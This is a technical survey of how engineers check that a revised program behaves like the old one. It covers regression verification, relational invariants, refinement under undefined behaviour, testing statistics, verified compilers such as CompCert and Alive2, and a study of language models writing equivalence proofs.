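# Checking that a new version of a program behaves like the old one: proofs, sandbox tests and systems that update themselves

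## What it means for two versions to behave the same

Most software in use is a revision of earlier software. Its owners fix faults, speed up slow parts or move the code to another language, and after each change somebody has to decide whether the new version still does what people relied on the old one to do. A regression is behaviour that was right in the old version but is wrong in the new one. Engineers usually look for regressions by regression testing, which means running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. *Regression Verification*, in which Strichman and Godlin propose replacing some of those runs with proofs, attributes the method's popularity to the fact that it doesn't require a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, separate from the program itself. Writing a specification is often as hard as writing the code. In regression testing,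 the old version serves as the standard, or reference version, instead.

"The same" has several meanings, and a check can establish one without establishing another. Functional equivalence means that the two versions give the same observable results for every permitted input. If the old version returns an answer and the new one hangs, they are not functionally equivalent. Partial equivalence is weaker and requires the same result only on inputs where both versions finish. Godlin and Strichman (2008), in *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures*, list six notions of equivalence. Their full equivalence combines partial equivalence with mutual termination, which means that one version finishes on an input if and only if the other does. For programs that run indefinitely, such as operating systems, they compare the sequences of outputs that the two versions produce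 from the same sequence of inputs.

Partial equivalence is weaker than it sounds. A program that loops forever on every input is partially equivalent to every other program. The relation can also hold between each version and the next but fail between the first and the last. Suppose version 1 returns 5 on some input, version 2 hangs on it and version 3 returns 6. On that input, version 2 meets the condition with both of the others, but versions 1 and 3 violate it because they return different results.

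Refinement is a one-way relation: the new version may do only what the old version or the specification allowed. It suits cases where more than one behaviour was allowed. If a function may return the entries of a list in any order, a new version that always sorts them is a refinement. Changing from the sorted version back to one that allows any order is not, because callers may by then depend on the sorting.

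### The midpoint of two numbers

A binary search finds an entry in a sorted array by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. Each step needs the midpoint of two positions, `lo` and `hi`. The obvious expression is `(lo+hi)/2`, and another is `lo+(hi-lo)/2`. They are equal in ordinary arithmetic, but Java's 32-bit integers only range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. A sum above the maximum wraps around to the bottom of the range, which amounts to subtracting 2³², and integer division drops the fraction.

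| lo | hi | (lo+hi)/2 | lo+(hi-lo)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 505 | 505 |
| 1,500,000,000 | 1,600,000,000 | −597,483,648 | 1,550,000,000 |
| −3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| −2,000,000,000 | 2,000,000,000 | 0 | −2,147,483,648 |

In the third row, the sum is 3,100,000,000, which wraps to −1,194,967,296, and half of that is the negative "midpoint". The two expressions agree whenever `0 ≤ lo ≤ hi` and the sum fits in the range, so tests with small positions give the same results for both.

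Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that the binary search he had written for Java's standard library contained the faulty line for about nine years, until it broke somebody's program. The textbook version, which Jon Bentley had proved correct and then tested in *Programming Pearls*, had the same fault for two decades. The fault appears only on arrays of about a billion elements or more, which nobody had in the 1980s. But almost exactly half of all pairs with 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi overflow, so a tester who drew pairs at random from the full range would have hit it within a few tries.

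An owner who replaces the first expression with the second wants the results to differ where the first was wrong, so a check that requires equivalence would reject the repair. Strichman and Godlin have the user decide whether each counterexample is a bug or a legitimate change. Because one edit can produce an exponential number of counterexamples, they planned to let the user describe the allowed differences once, as a formula. For the midpoint, the formula could require equal results wherever the sum fits and the true average elsewhere. *Methods to Improve Completeness of Regression Verification* (Veitsman, 2016) describes SymDiff, a Microsoft tool that can also check relations other than equality, such as that one version's output never exceeds the other's.

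Whether the repair is a refinement of the old version also depends on the programming language. The C standard leaves the result of signed overflow undefined, so a C program that overflows may do anything, and the repaired expression refines the faulty one for the positions a search uses. In Java the old expression has one definite result, −597,483,648, so the repair is neither equivalent to the old version nor a refinement of it. The repair does refine the specification "return the average, rounded down". Bloch himself missed the rule about signed overflow in C, and in 2008 he had to correct the repair he had first proposed for that language.

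### Permitted inputs and observable results

The last two rows of the table have negative positions, which a binary search never produces. If the same line is in a public function that averages any two integers, these inputs are permitted. The edit then changes the answer for −3 and 0. For −2,000,000,000 and 2,000,000,000, the old version gives the right answer, but the new version doesn't because `hi-lo` overflows. The same edit therefore fixes a bug when only binary-search positions are permitted and introduces a regression when any two integers are.

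Whether two programs are equivalent depends just as much on which results count as observable. In *Automatic Equivalence Checking of UF+IA Programs*, Lopes and Monteiro give each program a set of output variables. Two programs are partially equivalent if, starting from the same state, they end with the same values in those variables whenever both end. Their opening example compares a loop that counts `i` up from 0 to N with one that counts down from N. Both compute the same `k`. The second program then has a few extra lines only to set `i` to the value that the first would have left in it. If `i` is not an output, the two programs are equivalent even without those lines.

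In real code the list of inputs and outputs is longer. For Veitsman, the inputs are a function's parameters, the global variables it reads and the heap (the memory a program allocates as it runs). The outputs are its return value, the global variables it writes and, again, the heap. Errors belong on the list too. A negative midpoint makes Java throw an exception and makes C read outside the array, with unpredictable results. The program's owner decides whether the wording of an error message or a line in a log file counts, but may not know which of these other programs read.

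Most definitions of equivalence leave out timing, even though it can reveal secrets. A password check that stops at the first wrong character returns the same answer as one that always runs to the end, but an attacker who times the first check can learn how many characters were right. In *FreeSBee*, Ganz, Knothe and colleagues (2026) modified a C compiler to remove such early exits from code that handles secrets, deliberately changing the timing but not the results. On a sample door opener with AES encryption, the standard deviation of the decryption time fell from 78.8 to 19.3 processor cycles, while the average time rose. In the simplest of their timing models, decryption took between 64,100 and 105,600 cycles before the change and 200,100 in both the best and worst cases afterwards.

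Ordinary compilers can accidentally change a program's timing while preserving its return values. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six processor architectures, with many compiler versions and settings, and ran 44,604 experiments on the results. The libraries' programmers had replaced "if the secret bit is set, return x, otherwise y" with bit arithmetic that takes no branch. The compilers turned some of this arithmetic back into branches or memory accesses that depend on the secret. The code's running time could then depend on the secret too, which the programmers had used the arithmetic to prevent.

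### Why no algorithm checks every pair

Even after an owner has fixed the permitted inputs and the observable results, no single algorithm can correctly decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. This follows from Rice's theorem. In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that the only decidable properties of a program's behaviour are those that every program has or that none has.

No algorithm can decide whether any two programs are equivalent, because it could then also solve the halting problem, which is known to be impossible. Given any program P and input x, we can write two small programs. Program A ignores its own input, runs P on x, and then returns 0. Program B returns 0 immediately. If P finishes on x, A and B both return 0 for every input, so they are equivalent. If P runs forever, A never returns anything, so they are not. A perfect equivalence checker would therefore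 tell us whether P finishes on x. The same argument works for partial equivalence if A returns 1 instead of 0, since A and B are then partially equivalent exactly when P never finishes on x. *Proving Mutual Termination of Programs* (Elenbogen, 2014) uses a similar construction for mutual termination, comparing a function with one that does nothing and stops.

Strictly, the theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A real machine has finitely many states, so a program could in principle check them all, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, too many to check in practice.

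A given pair of versions may still be easy to compare. Elenbogen takes two ways of coding the Collatz rule (halve an even number, triple an odd one and add 1, and repeat). Whether the process always stops was a famous open problem at the time of the thesis, but it is simple to show that the two codings stop on the same inputs, because they make matching calls at each step. Godlin and Strichman (2013) argue in *Regression verification* that comparing two close versions tends to be easier than verifying one program from scratch, since nobody needs to say what the program should do and the problem splits naturally into smaller ones.

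There are three ways around the theorem. The first is to restrict the programs. Lopes and Monteiro accept only integer programs whose loops contain no "if" statements and whose inner loops run a number of times that does not depend on the outer ones. Even then, their method can fail to solve the equations that describe a loop. The second is to accept "don't know" as an answer, as Strichman and Godlin do. A verdict of "equivalent" is then reliable, but some equivalent pairs never get one. How often such a tool answers "don't know" depends largely on how it handles loops and recursion. The third is to test the programs and settle for evidence instead of proof.

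### Solvers, proof assistants and the trusted base

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers, bits or functions can be made true. To compare two versions, the user writes a formula that describes a counterexample, which here means 32-bit values of `lo` and `hi`, with 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, for which the two expressions differ. If the solver finds such values, the user can try them on both versions. If it shows that none exist, the versions agree on every permitted input. The solver can also run out of time before reaching either result.

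A solver treats the bits of the inputs as unknowns and rules out huge blocks of values with each contradiction it finds, instead of testing each input separately. The midpoint calculation has about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ permitted pairs of inputs, which would take 73 years to test at a billion a second. The documentation of SBV, a library that connects Haskell to such solvers, includes this example. The solver finds that the faulty expression overflows at `lo` = 2,147,475,456 and `hi` = 2,147,483,646, giving a midpoint of −4,097. It proves that the repaired expression equals the true average, computed with 64-bit numbers, for all permitted pairs.

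Solvers can't handle some arguments, typically those that need induction because they cover data of any size. For these arguments, people use a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). They write the proof in a formal language, and the assistant checks every step. It doesn't matter how they found the proof or whether anyone else can follow it, as long as the checker is sound and the theorem is the one the owner cares about.

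Those provisos are part of what engineers call the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold. It includes the checker, the model of the hardware, the runtime that executes the program and, if the proof is about source code, the compiler. Bentley's proof failed because of its model of arithmetic, not its logic. He described the faulty line as setting the midpoint to the average of the two positions, which is true for mathematical integers but can be false for 32-bit integers. Bloch concluded from this error that a programmer who has proved a program correct still has to test it. Schneider and colleagues found secret-dependent operations in a library whose source code had been formally verified to be free of them, in a proof that did not cover the compiler.

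### What a run of matching tests is worth

A differential test runs two versions of a program on the same input and compares the results. If the versions disagree on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all match is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Under this rule, called the rule of three, n independent tests without a mismatch bound the mismatch rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. A million such tests give a bound of three in a million, which still allows up to 3,000 mismatches a day in a service that answers a billion requests daily.

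The rule depends on four assumptions that are easy to break. First, the tests must come from the same distribution as real use. A million clean tests of the midpoint on short arrays bound the mismatch rate for short arrays but not for huge ones. A shadow test, which sends a copy of live traffic to the new version without using its answers, comes closest to the right distribution. Second, the mismatch rate must stay constant, so the rule doesn't cover a program that fails only after weeks of running or only on a leap day. Third, the comparison must catch every mismatch. Medical reviewers use the same rule for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for them, advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. Fourth, the tests must be independent. A thousand near-copies of one input provide little more evidence than one test,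 and Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that in the worst case ignoring even a slight correlation between failures leads to dangerously optimistic claims.

Even if every assumption holds, testing takes impractically long for very reliable systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli took a typical requirement for such systems, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. At a constant failure rate, this means one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester would wait on average 1.14 million years to see one, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement takes three times as long without a failure.

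Butler and Finelli also rule out the alternative of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. They fitted a curve to data on a program whose failure rate per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six recorded stages of repair. Even if the failure rate kept following that curve, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

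Comparing versions also cannot reveal a mistake that both share, because it produces no mismatch. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Two successive versions of one program have most of their code in common, so they presumably share even more mistakes. This is acceptable to an owner who only wants the old behaviour preserved, but a comparison that finds no mismatch is not evidence that the behaviour is correct.

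The strength of the 1993 argument depends on the kind of program. The argument concerns systems such as flight controls, which take in ten or more inputs a second and which testers can rarely run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli themselves calculate that testing a system with one input a day, at a tenth of a second per test, would take only 1.32 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise holds that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though it is unlikely to be practical in all of them. The most favourable case is a small function that keeps no memory of earlier calls. If one comparison takes a microsecond, three billion comparisons take 50 minutes and, without a mismatch, bound the mismatch rate at one in a billion. That bound holds only for inputs like those in the test. For most functions,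 nobody has three billion realistic inputs, so a generator has to produce them.

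## Proving two versions of a function equivalent

A proof of equivalence covers every permitted input, so it needs no generated inputs. For a single line such as the midpoint calculation, a solver can find the proof without help. Functions that call themselves are harder because they can run for any number of steps, while a solver needs a formula of fixed length. Godlin and Strichman's regression verification avoids this problem by comparing one step of the old version with one step of the new.

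### A recursive function and its rewrite

This function adds the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```c
int sum(int n) {
  if (n <= 0) return 0;
  return sum(n-1) + n;
}
```

A programmer turns the test round and swaps the order of the addition:

```c
int sum(int n) {
  if (n > 0) return n + sum(n-1);
  return 0;
}
```

The method starts by pairing each old function with its new counterpart, here the two versions of `sum`. It then replaces the recursive call in both bodies with the same uninterpreted function, U. The solver knows nothing about U except that equal inputs give equal results. Neither body is recursive any more, so each becomes an equation. Let n₁ and r₁ be the input and result of the old version, n₂ and r₂ those of the new one, and let ite(c, a, b) mean "a if c is true, otherwise b". The formula to prove is:

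```
  n₁ = n₂
∧ r₁ = ite(n₁ ≤ 0, 0, U(n₁−1) + n₁)
∧ r₂ = ite(n₂ > 0, n₂ + U(n₂−1), 0)
→ r₁ = r₂
```

The solver looks for values that satisfy the first three lines but make r₁ and r₂ differ. There are none. If n is zero or less, both results are 0. If n is positive, both versions apply U to the same number and get the same unknown value. They add n to it in different orders, but the sums are equal even if they overflow and wrap around.

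Strichman and Godlin express U with ordinary variables. They call the results of the two inner calls u₁ and u₂, and add to the formula the condition that if n₁−1 = n₂−1, then u₁ = u₂. If a function also uses global variables, the condition becomes that if the inputs and the globals it reads match before the calls, then the results and the globals it writes match afterwards. Their prototype merges the two versions into one C program and gives it to CBMC, a checker that turns C code into a logical formula.

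The argument is an induction on the depth of the recursion, so it is not circular to assume that the inner calls agree when proving that the outer calls do. Suppose both versions finish on some input. If neither calls itself, the solver's proof applies directly. Otherwise, every inner call has fewer levels of recursion below it than the outer call, so by induction, inner calls with equal inputs give equal results. The formula contains no other assumption about U, so the outer results are equal too. Godlin and Strichman took the idea from a rule by the computer scientist Tony Hoare for proving properties of a single recursive procedure.

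The induction considers only runs that finish, so it proves only partial equivalence, and the rule can accept a new version that never finishes. Godlin and Strichman have a separate rule for mutual termination, which means that both versions finish on the same inputs. The two versions of `sum` do, because both call themselves with n−1 exactly when n is positive.

### Equivalent versions that the rule rejects

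Now suppose the programmer unrolls the recursion, so that each call does the work of two:

```c
int sum(int n) {
  if (n <= 0) return 0;
  if (n == 1) return 1;
  return n + (n-1) + sum(n-2);
}
```

This version still returns the same results, but the rule can't prove it. The old version calls itself with n−1 and the new one with n−2, so the solver can assign the two inner results independently. For n = 2, it can set both U(1) and U(0) to 0, which gives 2 for the old version and 3 for the new one. Running both versions on 2 shows that this counterexample is spurious, because `sum(1)` is actually 1 and both return 3.

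A programmer can repair the proof by unrolling the old version as well, so that both versions call themselves with n−2. Veitsman distinguishes four types of unrolling and gives a proof rule that divides the inputs into separate regions. The rule first appeared in Strichman and Veitsman's *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions* (2016).

Using uninterpreted functions can also leave out facts the proof needs when there is no recursion. In *Regression Verification using Impact Summaries*, Backes, Person and colleagues describe a function that takes a number divisible by 4, adds 4 and calls a helper to test whether the result is even. The new version adds 2 instead, so the helper still always returns true. But Microsoft's SymDiff tool replaces the helper with an uninterpreted function and, because its inputs differ, reports that the versions differ. Putting the helper's code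 back into the formula would show that the versions are equivalent, but make the formula larger.

### Relational invariants and product programs

Godlin and Strichman's rule always assumes that a pair of calls with equal inputs gives equal results. In *Automating Regression Verification*, Felsing, Grebing and colleagues (2014) use a solver to search for an assumption that suits the pair. In their opening example, the old function is the original `sum`, and the new one, `sum2(n, s)`, carries a running total s. It returns s if n is zero or less, and otherwise returns `sum2(n-1, n+s)`. Compilers can make this form run without using more memory at each call. They aim to prove that `sum(n)` equals `sum2(n, 0)`.

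Assuming equal results for equal inputs doesn't help here, since the running total has no counterpart in the old version. The two runs are nevertheless linked at every step by

sum(n) + s = sum2(n, s).

If n is zero or less, both sides equal s. If n is positive, the left side is sum(n−1) + n + s and the right side is sum2(n−1, n+s), so the equation for n follows from the equation for n−1. Setting s to 0 gives sum(n) = sum2(n, 0). A statement like this, which links two runs and stays true from one step to the next, is called a relational invariant, or a coupling predicate by Felsing and colleagues. Such an invariant is often simpler than a description of what either program computes. Here, both functions compute n(n+1)/2 for positive n, which contains a square, but the invariant uses only addition.

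For loops, the usual device is a product program, a single program that runs both versions side by side. The two versions share no variables, so their steps can be interleaved without changing either result. Two loops with conditions c₁ and c₂ and bodies B₁ and B₂ become one:

```
while (c₁ or c₂) {
  if (c₁) B₁
  if (c₂) B₂
}
```

When the two loops are combined into one, a relational invariant of the pair becomes an ordinary invariant of the combined loop, so tools for checking a single program can work with it. If the two loops are identical, the equality of all their variables is a sufficient invariant, however complicated the calculation is. Earlier tools built on this idea mostly needed a person to supply the invariant.

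To find the invariant automatically, Felsing and colleagues leave a placeholder for it, R, and write down what R must satisfy. For the two sum functions, R relates the old input and result (n₁, r₁) to the new input, running total and result (n₂, s, r₂). Apart from cases in which only one version recurses, the conditions amount to these:

1. If n₁ ≤ 0 and n₂ ≤ 0, then R(n₁, 0, n₂, s, s).
2. If n₁ > 0, n₂ > 0 and R(n₁−1, r₁, n₂−1, n₂+s, r₂), then R(n₁, r₁+n₁, n₂, s, r₂).
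3. If n₁ = n₂, s = 0 and R(n₁, r₁, n₂, s, r₂), then r₁ = r₂.

Conditions of this form, with at most one conclusion about a placeholder, are called Horn constraints, and several solvers are designed for them. One, Eldarica, took about three seconds to find the relation "if n₁ = n₂, then r₁ + s = r₂". If a solver finds a relation, the versions are equivalent. It may instead return a counterexample, which is always genuine, or keep running without giving an answer.

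Felsing and colleagues tried their tool, Rêve, on 23 equivalent pairs of programs, each pair totalling 16 to 53 lines. Using the solver Eldarica, Rêve proved 20 of them equivalent, in 1.7 to 27.4 seconds each, but using the solver Z3 it proved only four. RVT, Godlin and Strichman's tool, proved eight, including one that Rêve could not, a version of the Ackermann function in which the result of one recursive call is the input to another. Rêve also disproved equivalence for all nine pairs that were not equivalent. The scores are weak evidence of how often either tool would succeed on everyday edits, because the researchers wrote many of the examples themselves and took three more from a list of cases known to be beyond RVT.

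One of the 20 successes, a comparison of two ways to count the decimal digits of a number, needed human help. The old version divides by 10 until nothing is left, while the new one handles four digits per round and is about seven times as fast. Rêve could prove them equivalent only after someone unrolled the old loop four times by hand. The tool also treated integers as unlimited, whereas C's integers can wrap around. When the researchers added wrap-around to the sum example, both solvers timed out after ten minutes. Rêve did not handle arrays or heap memory, and it assumed that the programs always finish.

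### Why a small change needs a small proof

Most functions in a revised program have the same text as before. If an unchanged function calls only functions already matched, the tool can replace it with an uninterpreted function without examining its body. Strichman and Godlin therefore split the comparison into many small ones, one for each pair of functions. If one function in a program of 1,000 has changed, a single successful proof can settle the whole comparison. If that proof fails, the tool can't skip the body of any function that depends on the changed one, directly or through others. Pointers also complicate the comparison, because the two versions keep the same data at different addresses, which makes their inputs look unequal.

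Backes and colleagues apply the same idea inside a function. Their tool marks the statements that an edit can affect through data or control flow, and compares only the behaviour those statements produce. For example, if a function updates `a` according to `x` and `b` according to `y`, and an edit changes only the test on `x`, the tool leaves `y` and `b` out of the comparison. They prove that this gives the same answer as comparing all of the function's behaviour, up to a chosen limit on the depth of loops and recursion.

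Strichman and Veitsman claim that the complexity depends on the semantic difference between the programs, not on their size. Measurements by Felsing and colleagues only partly support this. Felsing and colleagues put a 22-line pair inside larger programs, with the same code added to both versions. Rêve's time rose from 3.9 seconds at 22 lines to 5.7 at 32 and 8.0 at 42, so it roughly doubled as the length did. This is far better than exponential growth, but the programs were tiny.

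### When the new version should behave differently

All of this helps only if the versions are equivalent. In *Differential program verification*, a talk on his work at Microsoft Research, Lahiri says that equivalence of individual procedures "rarely holds" after new features, bug fixes or even refactoring. He gives no count, but the claim is almost true by definition for new features and bug fixes, which are meant to change what the program does. Refactoring often moves work from one procedure to another, which changes both procedures even though the program as a whole behaves as before.

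Lahiri's alternative is relative correctness: the new version must pass every check that the old one passed on the same input. The checks can be the programmer's own assertions or ones that a tool inserts, such as a test that an address is valid before each memory access. His example is a C function that copies text from `src` to `dst`, stopping at the end of the text or after `size-1` characters. The old loop reads the next character and then tests the count. The new one tests the count first:

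```c
for (; *src && i < size-1; i++)   // old
for (; i < size-1 && *src; i++)   // new
```

The order matters if `src` has exactly `size-1` readable characters and no end marker. After copying them all, the old version tries to read one more character, while the new one stops before that read. The two versions are therefore not equivalent if an invalid read counts as observable.

A checker that analyzes only the new version raises false alarms because it isn't given the condition that callers always supply valid addresses. For example, it can't rule out a call with `size` equal to 1 and an invalid `dst`. Proving relative correctness doesn't require writing such conditions down, since an invalid `dst` makes the old version fail too. SymDiff merges the two procedures into one product program and passes it to a standard verifier. The relational invariant is that the two runs have equal variables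 and memory, and that if the old run has passed every check so far, so has the new one.

Lahiri reports automatic proofs of this kind for security patches. The patches came from a public collection of buffer overflows in Apache, Sendmail and other open-source programs, and the proofs covered extracts of about 50 to 100 lines. The tool needed only simple invariants, such as one variable being no larger than its counterpart. He and colleagues applied similar ideas to about 100,000 lines of C#, looking for conditions that would distinguish a bug fix from a regression.

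Relative correctness is a much weaker guarantee than equivalence. A new version of the copying function that writes the letter "x" in place of every character would pass, since all its memory accesses are valid. The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs on which the old version failed a check.

### Automatic proofs for Rust refactorings

Full equivalence is the right standard for edits that are meant to leave a program's behaviour unchanged. One of the most common is to move a block of code into a new function and put a call in its place. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (Britton, Pak and Potanin, 2026) presents REM 2.0, a tool that makes this edit in Rust programs and can then try to prove that it preserved their behaviour. The Rust compiler's strict rules about which part of a program may change a value don't catch every mistake. In one example, modelled on a failed refactoring of the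 password server Vaultwarden, the new function receives a copy of an array instead of the array itself. The program compiles, but the function updates only the copy, so the caller's array doesn't change.

REM 2.0 uses two existing tools, Charon and Aeneas, to translate both versions into Coq. In the translation, a function that modifies its argument becomes a mathematical function that returns the modified value, so the mistake with the array shows up as a different result. REM 2.0 then generates a theorem stating that the old and new functions are equal and a short proof, which Coq checks. The programmer doesn't have to write any of this, but does have to trust that Charon and Aeneas translate the code correctly.

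Britton and colleagues tested this on 20 refactorings, ten of them small test cases and ten from a package they had written to imitate business software. REM 2.0 proved 19 of them equivalent. The small cases took about two seconds each and the others about four, after an initial translation that took 9 to 15 seconds. In the remaining case, Aeneas turned a loop into a recursive function, and Coq could not verify that the recursion would end. The researchers chose all 20 to suit the translators, which don't support closures, nested loops, concurrency or code marked as unsafe, so the success rate on ordinary Rust code is probably much lower.

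They also introduced a small error into each of the 19 proven refactorings, and Coq rejected every one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because this kind of proof can also fail when the behaviour hasn't changed. In the published examples, the proof replaces each function's name with its definition, and Coq checks whether the two sides reduce to the same expression. Such a proof would presumably fail for the first rewrite of `sum`, because `n + sum(n-1)` and `sum(n-1) + n` are equal but are not the same expression. This limitation hardly matters when a block of code is moved unchanged.

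### Language models as authors of the proof

Language models can also propose the invariants. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (November 2026), Wang, Miltner and Chen asked five models for equivalence proofs that a program could check. The test used 100 pairs of programs in each of two small languages invented for the study. One has unfamiliar symbols for operations such as addition. The other also reverses conditions, so that a loop runs while its condition is false. These differences made it harder for the models to rely on patterns learned from real languages.

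A proof in this format consists of claims about pairs of code fragments. Each claim is that if the two runs are related in a certain way before the fragments, they are related in a certain way afterwards. A checker tests whether each step follows the proof rules and whether the claims fit together. A model may leave a claim unproved as an assumption, which the SMT solver cvc5 then tries to confirm. In a second setup, the models could try to prove their assumptions and received up to two rounds of feedback on failed steps.

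| Model | Correct verdict in free text | Proof accepted without feedback | Proof accepted with feedback | Share of code left to the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100% | 94% | over 97% | 16% |
| Opus-5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 97.5% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 79.5% | 77% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 73.5% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | about 49% | 94% |

The last column covers the proofs accepted without feedback. Across all five models, feedback raised the acceptance rate from 56.4% to 79.7%. The verdicts are a poor measure of understanding because every pair in the study was equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%. Qwen3.8-27B gave the right verdict on 97% of the pairs but produced the fewest acceptable proofs.

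A model can also reach the right verdict through a false argument. In one pair, both programs compute a row of a Mandelbrot image pixel by pixel. The old version resets the variables x and y at the end of each pixel, and the new one resets them at the start of the next. In free text, Opus-5.5 correctly called the programs equivalent, but claimed that x and y match at the start of every round of the outer loop. They don't match between pixels. In one run, they were (0, 0) in the old version and (5, 0) in the new one. This claim would have failed the check in the formal proof, where Opus-5.5 instead gave an invariant with separate cases for the first pixel, the gap between pixels and the end of the row. It first left about 80% of the code to the solver, and needed two further rounds to fill in the rest.

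The models were also unreliable at checking their own claims. When Wang and colleagues had each model assess single claims from its proofs, the models accepted 27 of the 411 that cvc5 had refuted. Even when every assumption was true, the proof could still fail. GPT-6-Luna made assumptions that cvc5 fully confirmed in 161 first attempts, but 23 of those attempts were not valid proofs, mostly because one claim did not establish what the next required.

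Acceptance also means less for some models than for others, because many of their accepted proofs derived nothing and left all the code to cvc5. This was true of 50 of the 80 proofs that Qwen3.8-27B got accepted without feedback, and of 38 of the 81 by GPT-6-Luna. cvc5 could confirm so much because Wang and colleagues had kept only pairs whose equivalence it could confirm by itself, which it did by unrolling each loop a limited number of times. A proof that leaves a loop to cvc5 therefore doesn't cover runs that repeat the loop more times than that limit.

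## Checking that a compiler's output matches its input

A compiler translates source code into processor instructions and rewrites the program along the way to make it faster. Each rewrite produces a new version that should behave like the old one. Building a large program can involve thousands of rewrites, too many to review by hand, so compiler researchers have had to automate the comparison.

Researchers have used two strategies to check that a compiler's output matches its input. One is to prove the compiler correct once, for every program it will compile. The other, called translation validation, is to check each output against its input without proving the compiler itself correct. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces translation validation to Amir Pnueli and colleagues, who checked the translation of a program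 from the language Signal into C. George Necula then applied it to gcc, a widely used C compiler, checking one optimisation at a time.

### CompCert and the limits of its proof

CompCert is a C compiler written mostly in the proof assistant Rocq. Its correctness theorem guarantees that the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source program, provided that compilation succeeds and the program does nothing that the C standard leaves undefined, such as reading outside an array.

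In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined everything the theorem takes for granted. The fully proved part of CompCert starts from a typed program and ends with a list of abstract instructions. Most of the code that reads the source text, expands its macros and builds the typed program is unproved. After the proved part, more unproved code expands some of the abstract instructions, such as "copy this block of memory", into real ones and prints the result as text. A separate assembler and linker then produce the executable file. The theorem also relies on Rocq, whose developers have found about one critical bug in it a year.

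Bugs have turned up in these places. CompCert once misapplied the rule that decides which of two variables with the same name a line refers to, so it created an array of three bytes instead of four. It also printed some rarely used multiply-and-add instructions with their arguments in the wrong order. On four processor architectures, a mistake in the memory-copying code produced wrong programs without any warning.

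CompCert's proof still makes a large difference. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) cites a study in which Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested 11 C compilers and found 325 previously unknown defects. Only five were in CompCert, all in its unproved front end.

CompCert's main practical drawback is that the code it produces runs more slowly, because its developers can't add an optimisation without proving it correct. In *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), Berard and Kreckel of the nuclear company Framatome describe how this affects software that shuts down reactors. Engineers draw a diagram of connected blocks, a code generator turns it into C, and CompCert compiles the C. The C contains long runs of small memory copies, which CompCert compiled poorly because its optimisations did not apply to them. Berard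 and Kreckel extended a variant of CompCert to merge neighbouring copies, and moved most of their expansion into proved code. On real reactor-control hardware, the functions that route input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average, and less code had to be trusted without proof. Framatome had not yet added the change to its production tools.

The same toolchain also uses translation validation, because CompCert's theorem doesn't cover the step from diagram to C. A checker that shares no code with the generator confirms that the C code contains every block and connection in the diagram and nothing else, and that each block runs before the blocks that need its result.

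### Undefined behaviour and refinement

LLVM is part of compilers for C, C++, Rust and Swift. It had about 2.6 million lines of C++ when Lopes, Lee and colleagues published *Alive2* (2021), and they considered it impractical to prove all of that code correct. Their tool, also called Alive2, instead checks what LLVM's optimisations do to each function. It works on LLVM's intermediate representation, the language LLVM uses to represent a program between source code and machine code.

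One small optimisation replaces a comparison with its answer. Here x is a signed 32-bit integer:

```
before:  a = x + 1
         return a > x

after:   return true
```

The two versions agree for every x except 2,147,483,647, where the addition overflows. Signed overflow is undefined in C, so a C compiler can mark the addition with a flag that makes its result "poison" on overflow, which means the result is not guaranteed to have any particular value. Poison spreads through arithmetic and comparisons, so for this x the old version returns poison and the new one returns true.

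An equality check would reject the optimisation because poison and true are different. Alive2 checks refinement instead, which here comes to three rules:

- If the old version returns an ordinary value, the new one must return the same value.
- If the old version returns poison, the new one may return anything, but it must not do something worse, such as divide by zero.
- If the old version does something like dividing by zero, the new one may do anything at all.

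Alive2 represents each result as a value plus a flag for poison, and the SMT solver Z3 searches for an input that breaks a rule. There is none in this example, so the optimisation is correct. The reverse change, from `true` back to the comparison, would be wrong because it could turn an ordinary value into poison. Compilation routinely narrows behaviour in this way. *Alive2 Part 1*, an introduction to the tool, notes that an addition whose overflow is undefined in LLVM becomes a machine instruction that wraps around.

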